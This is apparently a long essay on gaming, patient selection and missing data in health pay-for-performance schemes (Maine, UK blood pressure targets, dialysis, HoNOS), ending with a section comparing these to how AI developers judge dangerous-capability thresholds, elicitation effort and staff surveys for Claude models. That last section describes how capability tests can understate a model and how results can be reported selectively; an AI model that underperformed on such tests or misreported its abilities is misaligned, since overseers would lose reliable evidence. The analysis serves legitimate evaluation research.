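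After the contract began, the share of the Office's outpatient clients in the most severe category fell by 7 percent, while the share among Medicaid clients rose by 2 percent. If these are percentage points, as seems likely, the two changes differ by about 9 clients in every 100. Shen also found a significant fall after adjusting for other factors.

Misreporting is unlikely to explain the fall in severity, although the programmes supplied the admission data used to measure it. A programme that wanted to show large reductions in use would exaggerate clients' severity at admission. If programmes did this, it would have hidden some of the selection, and the true fall in severity could be larger than Shen's estimate.

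The fall may reflect better referrals rather than programmes turning people away. Another group that studied Maine found that the contract led to more referrals and a better match between the severity of clients' problems and the intensity of their treatment. Sending a severely dependent drinker to residential care improves an outpatient programme's figures, but it may also be right for the drinker. The group also found a small increase in the dumping of unwanted clients, which could have been due to chance. To distinguish helpful referrals from rejection, researchers would have to check whether people who did not enter the outpatient programmes received treatment elsewhere.

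The difference between the Medicaid and Office groups may also overstate how far programmes avoided severe cases. If a programme with limited places accepted fewer severe clients from the Office, it might have had more room for severe Medicaid clients, so the contract itself may have caused some of the 2 percent rise.

Maine later tried a second contract with a base payment, bonuses, penalties, and quarterly instead of annual reviews. Researchers used records of 38,932 clients to compare programmes inside and outside the scheme. According to Carlo and colleagues, evaluators found no selection this time, but the contract did not improve the care process or the use of treatment either. The absence of selection is only mildly reassuring, because programmes that barely responded to the incentive had no need to choose their clients.

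### Blood pressure targets in British general practice

In 2004 the United Kingdom introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid general practices for meeting a long list of clinical targets. Under one target, a patient with high blood pressure counted as a success if the latest reading was no higher than 150/90, where the first number is the systolic pressure, measured as the heart beats. A doctor or nurse at the practice usually took the reading and entered it in the record.

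*Blood pressure recording bias during a period when the Quality and Outcomes Framework was introduced* (Carey et al., 2009) examines systolic readings from before and after the change. Carey and colleagues found that practices increasingly tended to record values just below the target instead of just above it. The theory of cut-offs predicts this bunching, and because it grew around the time of the new rule, a long-standing habit of rounding is a less likely explanation.

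Staff could produce such a pattern without writing down a false number. Blood pressure varies from minute to minute, and repeating a high reading is good practice. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure averages 154, and single readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 8. One reading has a 31% chance of meeting the target of 150 or lower. If the nurse repeats any failed reading up to twice and records the first success, the chance rises to 67%, although the patient's average pressure has not changed. This bias can arise even if no patients are left out, because the nurse repeats only the readings that miss the target.

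Doctors may also have treated patients until they just met the target, and researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using only the distribution of readings. They could learn more from a device that stores every reading automatically, or from later strokes and heart attacks, although those are slow to appear and have many other causes.

Practices could also change which patients counted. The Framework let them leave out patients for whom the target was unsuitable, such as those who refused treatment or were already on the highest dose they could tolerate. This "exception reporting" protected patients from harmful treatment and practices from unfair penalties, but it also gave practices a way to raise their pay.

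Payment rose with the success rate until the rate reached an upper threshold, after which further success earned nothing more. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, 60 of whom meet the target, and the upper threshold is 70%. The practice can reach the threshold by treating 10 more patients successfully. It can also exclude 15 of the 40 who missed the target, which raises its rate to 60 out of 85, or 71%, without improving anyone's blood pressure.

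In *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (2010), Gravelle, Sutton and Ma used the upper threshold to test for gaming. A practice that had fallen short of it could earn more by excluding additional patients, but one that had passed it could not. The researchers found signs that this difference affected how many patients practices excluded, which it should not have done if practices excluded patients purely on medical grounds.

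This design identifies selection better than a simple rise in exclusions would, since practices might have excluded more people after 2004 merely because they had learned how to use the form. However, practices that fall short may also have more patients who refuse treatment or cannot tolerate it, so the test is convincing only to the extent that the researchers adjusted for such differences. It also cannot show which exclusions were wrong or whether the remaining patients' readings were accurate.

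### English drug services paid by results

From 2012, England ran a pilot in eight areas that paid drug treatment services partly for their clients' recovery, including abstinence and leaving treatment without needing to return. *The impact of paying treatment providers for outcomes* (Mason and colleagues, 2015) compared the pilot areas with the rest of England before and after the pilot began.

The outcomes that the pilot rewarded did not all improve. *Drug treatment service procurement*, a systematic review of ways to buy such services, summarises the evidence on payment by results:

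| Outcome | Change under payment by results |
|---|---|
| Abstinence during treatment | Higher |
| Not injecting during treatment | Higher |
| Completing treatment | Lower |
| Completing treatment and not coming back | Lower |
| Waiting time for treatment | Longer |

The reviewers concluded that payment by results did not improve recovery. The two outcomes that improved usually depend on what clients tell staff during treatment and how staff record it. A return to treatment appears in another record, which is harder for the first service to influence. The two kinds of outcome may therefore differ because services recorded abstinence more generously.

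But inflation does not explain the fall in completions. Staff have some discretion over when to declare a treatment complete, so a service that only wanted better figures would have declared more completions. Services may have kept clients for longer because they risked losing money if someone left too soon and relapsed. Clients may use fewer drugs while they are in treatment, so longer stays could produce more abstinence and fewer completions without any misreporting.

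Comparing pilot areas with other areas removes the effect of national trends, but it does not separate the effects of misreporting, selection and changes in care. Longer waits could also have changed who started treatment. People who give up while waiting never appear in the outcome figures, even if the service was not trying to avoid them.

### Dialysis patients who would lower a clinic's score

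Medicare's Quality Incentive Program, which links a dialysis facility's payment to the quality of its care, shows selection more clearly because its criteria change every year. Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and most patients return to the same facility several times a week for years. A facility can improve its score by treating patients better or by getting rid of patients who are likely to lower it.

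Patients with poor results are often very ill and may change facilities for many reasons, so a high rate of departure among them does not show that they left because of the payment incentive. Bertuzzi, Eliason and colleagues, in *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay*, addressed this problem by using the yearly changes in Medicare's criteria. A patient with a particular condition might lower a facility's score under one year's rules but not affect it under another's. If patients with the same condition leave more often when they count against the facility, that suggests the incentive plays a part.

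They found that patients who would lower a facility's score were between 14.3% and 71.5% more likely to switch to another one. These are relative increases, so if 10 out of 100 similar patients would normally switch, about 11 to 17 would switch if they were going to lower the score. Where patients moved often suggested that the choice had not been theirs.

Bertuzzi and colleagues report that facilities also worked harder to improve care under certain conditions. The payment rule therefore produced both the response Medicare wanted and one it did not. A rise in the average score would have reflected both, so anyone who looked only at the average could have mistaken the departures for better treatment.

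Misreporting is a poor explanation for the departures, because a wrong entry in a quality report does not move a patient to another facility. The test does not show whether facilities also misreported results for the patients who stayed. It also does not apply directly to hospital wards that score patients once at admission and once at discharge, since a ward has less time to learn which patients will do badly. A community mental health team that sees people for years is more like a dialysis facility in this respect.

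### Faster recovery from depression in Washington State

Washington State's Mental Health Integration Program offers better evidence of real improvement. It provided depression care through community health clinics that mainly served poorer patients. The state then made a substantial part of the clinics' funding depend on how they delivered that care, such as whether they followed up with patients promptly and consulted a psychiatrist about those who were not improving.

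*Quality Improvement With Pay-for-Performance Incentives in Integrated Behavioral Health Care* (Unützer et al., 2012) compared 1,673 adults with depression from before the incentives were introduced with 6,304 from after. Patients in the later group received more timely follow-up and improved sooner. The hazard ratio for responding to treatment was 1.73 (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.14), meaning that at any given time, a patient in the later group who had not yet responded was 73% more likely to do so in the next short period than a similar patient in the earlier group.

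Inflated scores are a less likely explanation here than in Maine, for two reasons. Patients answered the depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, so clinicians did not choose the answers. The state also paid mainly for follow-up and consultation, not for lower depression scores. A clinic could have exaggerated how often it contacted patients, but that would not have made them report fewer symptoms. The payments could also plausibly have helped patients recover, since a doctor who sees a patient again quickly can change a treatment that is not working.

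More frequent measurement could still account for part of the gain. Carlo and colleagues describe a second evaluation, from 2017, which found that patients under the payment scheme were more likely to have a follow-up contact, a psychiatric case review and a PHQ-9 assessment. Suppose a patient recovers in week 5. A clinic that gives the questionnaire every 4 weeks will record the recovery in week 8, but one that gives it every 12 weeks will not record it until week 12, so the first clinic's patient will appear to recover a month sooner. Frequent testing also makes it more likely that a patient will be tested on an unusually good day and count as recovered.

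A comparison over time also cannot prove that the payment caused the improvement, as Unützer and colleagues themselves said. The clinics were still gaining experience with the programme and might have improved anyway. The patients also changed, and Unützer and colleagues adjusted for recorded characteristics but could not adjust for unrecorded ones. Carlo and colleagues list the study among those with a statistically significant result in the category that covers gaming and selection, but do not explain what differed. The study makes misreporting an unlikely explanation for the improvement and better care a plausible one, but selection and more frequent measurement could also have contributed.

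### Paying for treatment instead of results

A randomised trial that Carlo and colleagues describe removes much of this doubt about cause. It tested extra payments for delivering the Adolescent Community Reinforcement Approach, an established treatment for young people with drug or alcohol problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole groups to the payment scheme or to ordinary funding, so neither a general trend nor the choice of who joined the scheme could easily explain a difference.

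Therapists under the payment scheme were more likely to show that they could deliver the treatment competently, and their patients were more likely to receive the intended amount of it. But the patients were no more likely to be in remission. A later analysis found that patients who received the intended amount spent a larger share of days abstinent. This is weaker evidence, because motivated teenagers may both attend more sessions and use fewer drugs. The scheme's benefit for patients therefore remained uncertain.

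Delaware had a similar result when it paid its only detoxification provider to move more of its frequent patients into further treatment. More of them entered further treatment, but only 8% of those episodes reached the intended length, which was 60 days for most outpatients and 30 days for residential patients. Evaluators found no sign that the provider had selected easier patients.

Of the 17 schemes in the review, evaluators measured the process of care in 15 and found a significant improvement in 12. They measured clinical outcomes in only 5 and found an improvement in 3. They checked for gaming or selection in 8. Carlo and colleagues count 1 scheme with gaming (Maine's first contract) and 3 with changes in patient mix that might reflect selection. Because nobody checked the other 9 schemes, these counts are a poor guide to how common gaming and selection are.

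## Missing scores and reluctant raters

A funder that pays for outcomes needs scores from the start and end of care for most patients. English mental health services have struggled to supply these scores, although HoNOS became compulsory in 2003 and policymakers spent more than a decade preparing to base payment on it. Missing scores can be a sign of selection, but England's gaps appeared long before any money depended on the scores, which suggests clinicians had other reasons for not recording them.

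### From a compulsory form to 21 groups

In April 2003, the National Health Service (NHS) in England introduced a compulsory national dataset for mental health that included HoNOS. Clinicians were supposed to rate every patient with complex needs at least once a year (Jacobs and Moran, 2010, *Uptake of mandatory outcome measures in mental health services*). The scores did not affect the income of mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these services, because block contracts paid them a fixed sum for serving an area, however many patients they treated.

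The government wanted to replace block contracts with "payment by results", which general hospitals already used. The name is misleading because, as NHS Providers points out in *Unlocking reform and financial sustainability*, "results" has always meant the amount of treatment, not its effect on patients' health.

To pay by amount, the NHS needed case-mix groups, and from April 2012 it required trusts to sort most adult patients into 21 "clusters" (one of them unused). Clinicians used a form called the Mental Health Clustering Tool, which took most of its items from HoNOS:

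1. The clinician rated the patient's current problems on the HoNOS items, and past problems, such as repeated self-harm, on a few extra ones.
2. The clinician decided whether the patient's condition was non-psychotic, psychotic or organic (such as dementia).
3. The clinician chose the cluster that best fitted the ratings. A computer program could suggest clusters and give a probability for each, but the clinician had the final say.
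4. The clinician reviewed the choice after a set period, which ranged from 4 weeks for a psychotic crisis to a year for some other clusters.

Each cluster was to have a price. A patient in the "first-episode psychosis" cluster, for example, would have brought a trust about £10,600 for 12 months of care, and a trust that spent less would have kept the difference.

HoNOS would then have helped set the price and measured the outcome, so a high first score would have raised both the payment and the apparent improvement, like a low function score at admission in Medicare.

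### The clinician as coder

In a general hospital, doctors record diagnoses and procedures, and administrative staff called clinical coders translate them into payment codes. Doctors may not know what each code is worth, and coders do not diagnose patients. Under clustering, the same clinician chose the ratings, saw which cluster they led to, and could change either.

Dividing the work is an imperfect safeguard, because the hospital employs the coders too. But it makes misreporting harder, since the coder, who knows how payment works, usually has to rely on somebody else's notes. A psychiatric nurse who knew the clusters well could move a patient to a better-paid one by changing a single doubtful item from mild to moderate. She might do this to get the patient more care, like the sympathetic supervisor in Prendergast and Topel's model.

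Clinicians' mistakes could also reduce what their trust was paid. In early trials, some clinicians filled in the form at the end of a hospital stay, when the patient was much better, and so put the whole stay in a cluster for common mental health problems instead of "psychotic crisis". Training staff to avoid this mistake would have raised recorded severity without exaggeration.

Other errors were more ordinary. Capita (2013), which audited the cluster data, reported inaccurate clusters and wrong start or end dates.

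### The plan for April 2017

In 2016, NHS England and NHS Improvement told commissioners, who buy care for their local area, to move away from block contracts. Commissioners could instead pay a fixed price for each episode of care, using the clusters, or a sum for each person in the local population, adjusted for how much care the population was likely to need (capitation). Both approaches had to link part of the payment to quality and outcomes.

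HSJ's *New guidance published to help mental health sector move away from block contracts* reported that commissioners and trusts had until 23 December to sign the new contracts, which would start the following April. The guidance told them to choose three to seven outcome measures and warned that withholding money from struggling trusts could create an "adversarial relationship". Its example of a clinician-rated measure was HoNOS.

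Oxford Health, a trust the government used as an example, already had a contract of this kind. A fifth of its income was to depend on performance, according to an article in The Conversation. One measure of patients' functioning was a questionnaire that staff and patients completed together. Another was a symptom checklist that staff filled in alone, which gave them more freedom to skew the result.

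Jacobs, Chalkley and Aragón (2018) reported in *Funding approaches for mental health services* that very few commissioners and trusts had given up block contracts. Many commissioners were unsure which of the two new approaches to adopt. Some contracts paid for outcomes, but few linked outcomes to the clusters.

The clusters were also a poor basis for prices, because costs varied too much. Jacobs and colleagues found that trusts' costs ranged from 25% below the average to 55% above it. Within some clusters, the highest cost was ten times the lowest. Some of this variation came from bad data and some from real differences in care, but either would have made a national price unfair.

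HoNOS scores themselves predicted only weakly what a patient would cost. Twomey, Prina and colleagues (2016), in *Utility of the Health of the Nation Outcome Scales (HoNOS)*, followed 1,343 patients with depression, anxiety and similar conditions in south London for a year. They tested whether each item predicted who would be among the most expensive tenth of patients. After adjusting for other differences, they found that only one of the 12 items, self-injury, did. Each extra point on that item went with 41% higher odds. The total score did not predict who would be in the most expensive tenth, but in a second analysis using the full range of costs, each extra point went with about 3% more spending.

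That study left out patients with psychosis, so it cannot show that HoNOS is useless for pricing in general. Earlier work in Australia and New Zealand found that patient groups based partly on HoNOS were related to cost, but the groupings were also based on facts such as age and diagnosis. Twomey and colleagues point out that the HoNOS items may have contributed little to the result.

Despite these problems, Jacobs and colleagues wanted to improve the clusters instead of scrapping them, reasoning that even a flawed record of activity protects mental health services better than no record. A general hospital that treats more patients can send a larger bill. If the commissioner's budget does not grow, the money has to come from services on block contracts, which have no comparable record of what they do.

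### The replacement for clusters

By contrast, NHS England's *Mental Health currency review* (2021) judged the clusters not fit for purpose. Nine years after the clusters became compulsory, some trusts still did not report them every month. Trusts blamed the time the form took and said the clusters had little clinical meaning, partly because nobody regularly updated them. Many trusts had developed their own ways of grouping patients. HFMA's *New mental health resource groups could replace clusters* also said the clusters were not widely used, though some trusts relied on them more than others.

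The replacement is called Mental Health and Neurodevelopmental Resource Groups. These sort patients by age, type of condition and where they receive care, such as a hospital ward or a crisis team. NHS England's *Mental Health and Neurodevelopmental Resource Groups Guidance* (2026) describes these as data that services already collect, so clinicians have no extra form to fill in. Talking therapies have a separate system, in which severity comes from questionnaires that patients answer themselves.

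A HoNOS rating therefore no longer decides a patient's group. The groups also have no national prices yet, and the *Mental health and neurodevelopmental resource groups guidance* (2025) made any future link to payment subject to consultation. NHS England still plans to add clinical outcomes to the groups and to tie incentives to outcomes "over time". For now, it warns that so many patient-reported scores are missing that using them with the groups "may be misleading".

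### How many patients had scores

Jacobs and Moran looked at 84 trusts and other local bodies that provided mental health care. In the 2004/05 financial year, only 44 of them returned any HoNOS scores, and on average those 44 had scores in 9.6% of their records. This share ranged from 0.01% to 56%. A year later, 37 returned scores, and the average share was 9.4%.

Even these figures overstate how much the ratings can show about outcomes, because measuring change takes two ratings. In one of the trusts with the highest collection rates, only 6% of episodes of care had two.

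Cambridgeshire did much better a decade later, though most of its patients still lacked the pair of scores that its researchers needed:

| Patients entering services, 2012 to 2017 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No HoNOS score | 9,376 | 36.0% |
| At least one score, but not both a first and a discharge score | 9,845 | 37.8% |
| Both a first and a discharge score | 6,813 | 26.2% |
| All patients | 26,034 | 100% |

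The researchers estimated that creating the dataset took more than 10,000 hours of clinicians' time, including training. That is about an hour and a half for each usable pair.

Scores were also missing more often for patients who were more ill. Twomey and colleagues originally considered studying patients with any psychiatric disorder, but HoNOS scores were missing for about 25% of those with less severe disorders in community services and for more than 65% of those with more severe disorders who were using hospital care. They therefore restricted the study to the first group. An average of the recorded scores would have made the trust's patients look healthier than they were.

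### How dropouts raise the average

Missing discharge scores can make a service look better even if every recorded score is correct. Suppose 100 patients start treatment with a HoNOS score of 12. Of these, 60 complete it and leave with a score of 6. The other 40 stop coming after a few weeks, when an accurate rating would have been 11. The average improvement for all 100 patients is 4 points, but the recorded average depends on how many of the dropouts the service manages to rate:

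| Dropouts with a final score | Coverage | Average recorded improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 70% | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 80% | 4.8 points |
| 40 | 100% | 4.0 points |

If the funder pays a bonus for an average improvement of 5 points, a service that ignores its dropouts will earn the bonus, while one that traces half of them will miss it even though its patients did equally well. A service that raises its coverage from 60% to 80% will also appear to get worse. AI developers can raise an average in the same way by publishing only some of their test results.

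The article in The Conversation suggested that services might do this on purpose by not asking dropouts to fill in questionnaires. Staff could easily justify it to themselves, since people who have left treatment may not want to hear from the service, and the extra money could improve care for others. The article raised this as a risk and gave no figures on how often it happens.

Missing scores can also make a service look worse than it is, because some people stop coming when they feel well and the service never records their recovery. The direction of the bias depends on why people leave, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

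In Cambridgeshire, patients with non-psychotic conditions who had both scores improved by about 4 points. Suppose coverage in this group was 26%, as it was across the trust. If the unscored patients did not change, the true average improvement was only about 1 point. The average improvement would be zero only if the unscored patients got worse by an average of 1.4 points. So the group probably improved overall, provided the ratings were fair, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. When comparing two services with different coverage, uncertainty of this size would usually matter more than the difference between their averages.

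### Why first scores rose in Cambridgeshire

Between 2012 and 2017, patients' first HoNOS scores in Cambridgeshire rose for non-psychotic conditions and psychosis. The trend was statistically significant, but the date of assessment explained only 0.4% of the variation in first scores for non-psychotic conditions and 2.4% for psychosis. Total scores did not rise for patients with dementia and other organic conditions, although their scores for cognition, disability and daily living did.

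The researchers suggested that patients were arriving in a worse state. If demand grows faster than staff numbers, a service may accept only people with more serious problems. Total scores for dementia did not rise, which fits this explanation reasonably well. Doctors were referring more people early for a diagnosis, which would have balanced any increase in severity among the rest.

A change in scoring could have produced the same trend. Trusts had to use the clustering tool from April 2012, so clinicians were learning a new form, and many of them expected it to decide their funding. They may have recorded problems more fully, or chosen the higher score when unsure.

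For patients with non-psychotic conditions, item scores for self-harm and depression rose while those for relationships fell. This is limited evidence that clinicians had not just become stricter about everything, since the relationships score should then have risen too. The pattern could still reflect a shift in how clinicians rated particular items, or a real change in the kind of problem that patients had.

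Missing scores are a third possible explanation. The trend was calculated only from patients with both a first and a discharge score. If staff became better at recording discharge scores for the most seriously ill, the average first score among the patients included would rise even if new patients were no sicker and staff scored them as before. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask trained raters to score old and recent case notes, without knowing the dates, for patients with and without a discharge score.

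### Why trusts did not collect the scores

Jacobs and Moran conducted 28 interviews to find out why coverage was so low. They visited one trust with relatively high coverage and one with lower coverage, and spoke to policymakers and experts in measuring outcomes.

Clinicians' most important complaint was that they heard nothing back after submitting the ratings. Many compared this to pouring information "into a black hole". They did not see how the scores would help them treat patients. A rating can show a clinician whether a patient is improving only if it comes back in time, alongside an earlier one.

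Computer systems made this worse. One interviewee said the networks were down 20 to 30% of the time. Clinicians who wanted useful reports often had to design their own software without support from the trust.

Most clinicians did not regard time as a major obstacle. One said HoNOS took only a couple of minutes once they were used to it. Most did not see training as a barrier either, but many staff had no formal training in the scale, which casts doubt on the scores they did record.

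Supporters of HoNOS valued its coverage of social problems as well as symptoms. Critics thought that it was not sensitive enough to detect change, particularly in specialist services, and that it neglected the patient's own view.

Clinicians also worried that managers would use outcomes to judge individual performance. One interviewee said the service was a long way from a culture in which people did not mind others seeing their scores.

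The two trusts supplied at most 12 of the 28 interviews, so the evidence on ordinary clinicians' views comes from a small sample. People may also find it easier to tell a researcher about a broken computer than about their fear of looking bad.

Jacobs and Moran then used a statistical model to test which features of a trust went with higher coverage. Three of the 16 features they included were statistically significant:

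- **Recording of ethnicity.** A trust that recorded ethnicity for 10 percentage points more of its patients had HoNOS scores for about 1.3 points more. Trusts that kept good records in one respect tended to do so in others.
- **Contact with community nurses.** Coverage was about 2.3 points higher where 10 points more of the patients surveyed had seen a community psychiatric nurse in the past year. These trusts may have been better at keeping in touch with people after they left hospital.
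- **Number of admissions.** Trusts with more admissions had lower coverage, perhaps because their staff were busier or because large organisations are harder to coordinate.

This evidence is modest because at most 70 trusts had complete data for the model, and you would expect about one of the 16 features to appear significant by chance. The last result also fits poorly with the interviews, in which clinicians said time was not the main problem. Filling in one form may take two minutes, but remembering to do it for every patient on a crowded ward is harder.

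### Neglect or strategy?

HoNOS scores brought trusts no income in 2004, so trusts cannot have left them blank for financial gain. This is the best reason to think that most of the gaps began as neglect. The link with ethnicity records also suggests neglect, since a trust trying to hide poor outcomes would have no reason to be careless about recording ethnicity too.

The gaps in south London also ran against a trust's financial interest under the planned prices. Scores were missing mostly for patients with severe disorders, who would usually have brought in more money, and a trust cannot claim the higher price for a patient it has not rated. This pattern fits practical difficulties better than a financial motive, since it is hard to complete a form about the past two weeks for someone who has just arrived in crisis.

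Under a bonus for good outcomes, however, the same gaps could help the trust, because patients with severe disorders may recover less. A funder that introduced such a bonus would find many severe cases missing and might conclude that the trust was cheating. The funder would need records from before the bonus to see that the gaps were already there.

Trusts sometimes appeared to treat the requirement strategically. Some used confusion about whether HoNOS was compulsory as a reason not to push staff to complete it. Others promoted it while applying to become a foundation trust, a status that gave trusts more independence. Applicants had to show that they offered value for money, and they wanted to prove that they followed the rules. Interviewees said that boards lost interest in HoNOS once their trusts had the status.

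In the statistical model, trusts about to apply had coverage about 6 percentage points higher than others. The difference was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports the interviewees' account. But the account is plausible, and it suggests that coverage was low partly because trusts had little to lose by ignoring the rule, even if their neglect did not begin as an attempt to distort the results.

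Doubts about validity probably mattered too, though they are hard to separate from the other reasons. A clinician who thinks a scale is too crude will put off completing it when the ward is busy, and will mind less if the computer loses the score. The later finding that most HoNOS items did not predict costs suggests that some scepticism about clusters was justified.

### Paying for the form

Several of Jacobs and Moran's interviewees expected completion rates to become extremely high if payment depended on HoNOS. Others feared that this link would give staff a reason to record inaccurate scores, because clinicians fill in the scale themselves. Tying payment to HoNOS may well have both effects.

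NHS England later tried paying for the act of measurement. Its *Commissioning for Quality and Innovation (CQUIN) scheme for 2022/23* (2022) made 1.25% of a trust's contract value depend on a short list of targets. One of these was routine outcome monitoring in mental health, with half its value for community services and half for services for children and new mothers. The payment rose evenly between a minimum and a maximum level of performance:

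share of payment earned = (performance − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

In one of the scheme's general examples, the minimum is 25% and the maximum is 80%. The trust reaches 63%, so it earns (63 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25), or 69%, of the money.

The incentive was small. If all five mental health targets applied to a trust, outcome monitoring in community services was worth 0.125% of its contract, or £375,000 on a £300 million contract. A reliable computer system could easily have cost more. Two earlier, related payment schemes for specialised mental health services did not shorten hospital stays, according to Cutler, Norman and colleagues in *Understanding views on prospective value based mental healthcare payment reform*. Those schemes had a different aim, but their results are another reason not to expect much from modest bonuses.

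Australian hospitals have a more direct reason to complete HoNOS, because the score helps set the price of each admission. Paying for results would go a step further. Cutler and colleagues consulted government officials, providers, patients and carers in 2023 about rewarding better mental health outcomes. Most agreed with the principle, but obstacles included disagreement about which outcomes matter to patients and limited collection and use of good data.

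In New Zealand, which also collects HoNOS nationally, Te Pou's *PRIMHD Summary Report* (2026) warned that incomplete 2025 data from a few health districts affected the national totals.

Payment for completed forms gives staff no direct reason to prefer a high or low score. But it does reward them for submitting something, and a busy clinician could copy the first rating onto the discharge form. Coverage would rise, but patients with copied ratings would appear not to have improved.

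## When a developer's own judgement decides release

In English mental health services, the clinician who rated a patient could also choose the payment group based on those ratings. AI developers have even more discretion over their own models. The same company usually sets the capability threshold, chooses and runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. It also earns money if the model is released.

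Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies' own documents, especially system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and testing. These documents show where a company could have skewed its judgement and what it stood to gain, but they can't show whether it did skew its judgement, because there is no comparison with what people with no stake in the release would have decided from the same evidence.

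### From the threshold to the tests

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold for automated AI research. It worries that a model able to do this work could speed up AI development until the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk no longer kept up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, describes how the company decided that the model fell short of this threshold. The process involves judgement at every step:

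| Step | What the developer has to judge | Cheaper answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the threshold | How much ability is dangerous | A level that models are unlikely to reach soon |
| Choosing proxy tests | Which tasks stand for the danger, and what score matters | Tasks and scores beyond the model's reach |
| Elicitation | How much effort to put into getting the best performance | Little effort |
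| Reading the results | Whether mixed evidence means the model has reached the threshold | "Not reached" |
| Sign-off | Whether the remaining doubt should delay the release | Release now |

A model crosses Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic calls this a very high bar because the model must manage long projects, not just most of a researcher's short tasks. A model that did nine tenths of the job would still fall below it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that such a model could still be dangerous. Research could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

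Other developers' thresholds also contain words that people can read differently. According to METR's comparison of company policies, OpenAI's "High" level covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and its "Critical" level covers those that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow more flexibility, while xAI and Magic rely more on numerical test results.

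**The proxy tests.** Developers can't wait to see whether a model causes harm, so they test something that stands in for the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an association of AI developers, describes three common approaches:

- A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model with an earlier one that the developer judged safe enough to release.
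- A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a skill that experts think an attacker would otherwise lack, such as laboratory technique.
- A *threat simulation assessment* has people attempt a simulated version of much of an attack, some with the model and some without.

Anthropic's tests for AI R&D-4 resemble bottleneck assessments. In one set, the model attempts scaled-down versions of Anthropic researchers' projects. An entry-level researcher should manage most of the tasks, so a score below 0.6 rules out the model having reached the threshold, while a score above 0.6 only calls for closer scrutiny. According to Anthropic's system cards, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 that November. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612.

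By then Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated research tests. Anthropic said that the tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold and that it would probably stop using them. The decision therefore came to depend more on opinion just as the models were approaching the threshold.

Developers can also change the threshold they judge a score against. In a biology trial, experts used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected how hard it is to turn a protocol into laboratory work.

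People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, too many to trigger either the old warning or the new one, so the change did not affect the decision. But the change widened the margin from 2.1 failures to 4.8. A later model that lowered the average to 3 would have triggered the old warning but not the new one.

One research test asks the model to make a piece of code run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a best speed-up of 190 times with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200 times and about 40 hours to reach 300. The same model therefore seemed able to do slightly less than a day's work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's with the experimental one.

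A developer that wanted a low score could decide not to build the better scaffold, but weak elicitation can also be accidental. Claude Opus 4 did worse on the set of research projects than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440. Anthropic suggested this might be partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also made several choices that would tend to raise the hazard rating. It tested versions of the model without safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do, and used the highest score any version achieved. It ran the automated research tests 30 times and usually reported the best result. It also published the 427 figure, although this weakened its argument that the model was below the threshold.

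Under time pressure, Anthropic relied on Opus 4.6 to help repair the testing software and analyse the results. Anthropic warned that teams in this position may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own.

### Asking staff whether the model could do the job

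With the automated tests used up, Anthropic based its AI R&D-4 judgement mainly on a survey of its own technical staff. It had run similar surveys before and ran another for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the later survey's results.

| Model | Staff asked | First answers | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
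| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 | None thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's work | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | 2 called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 2 thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, 3 thought this likely within three months, 11 thought it unlikely | 0 of 16, after follow-up |
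| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 thought it could already replace one, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | Clarification would probably lower the numbers |

In the first two surveys, staff spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work, and Anthropic then asked them whether it could completely automate a junior researcher. Anthropic had decided in advance that it would conclude that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of the staff said yes and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Eight of the 18 people asked about Opus 4.5 could have said yes and the first condition would still have been met. But eight experienced researchers saying that a model could do a colleague's job would be a strong reason to take the possibility seriously.

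For Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead asked staff whether three months of improvements to the scaffold and tools would give the model a better than 50% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher. It set no fixed rule this time, but said it would expect many people in most areas of research to answer yes if a model had crossed the threshold.

Five of the 16 gave an answer that pointed towards the threshold, and Anthropic contacted all of them. It had reason to, since several had also given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

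This description was not quite accurate. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. METR said a more accurate description was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question directly, and it expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

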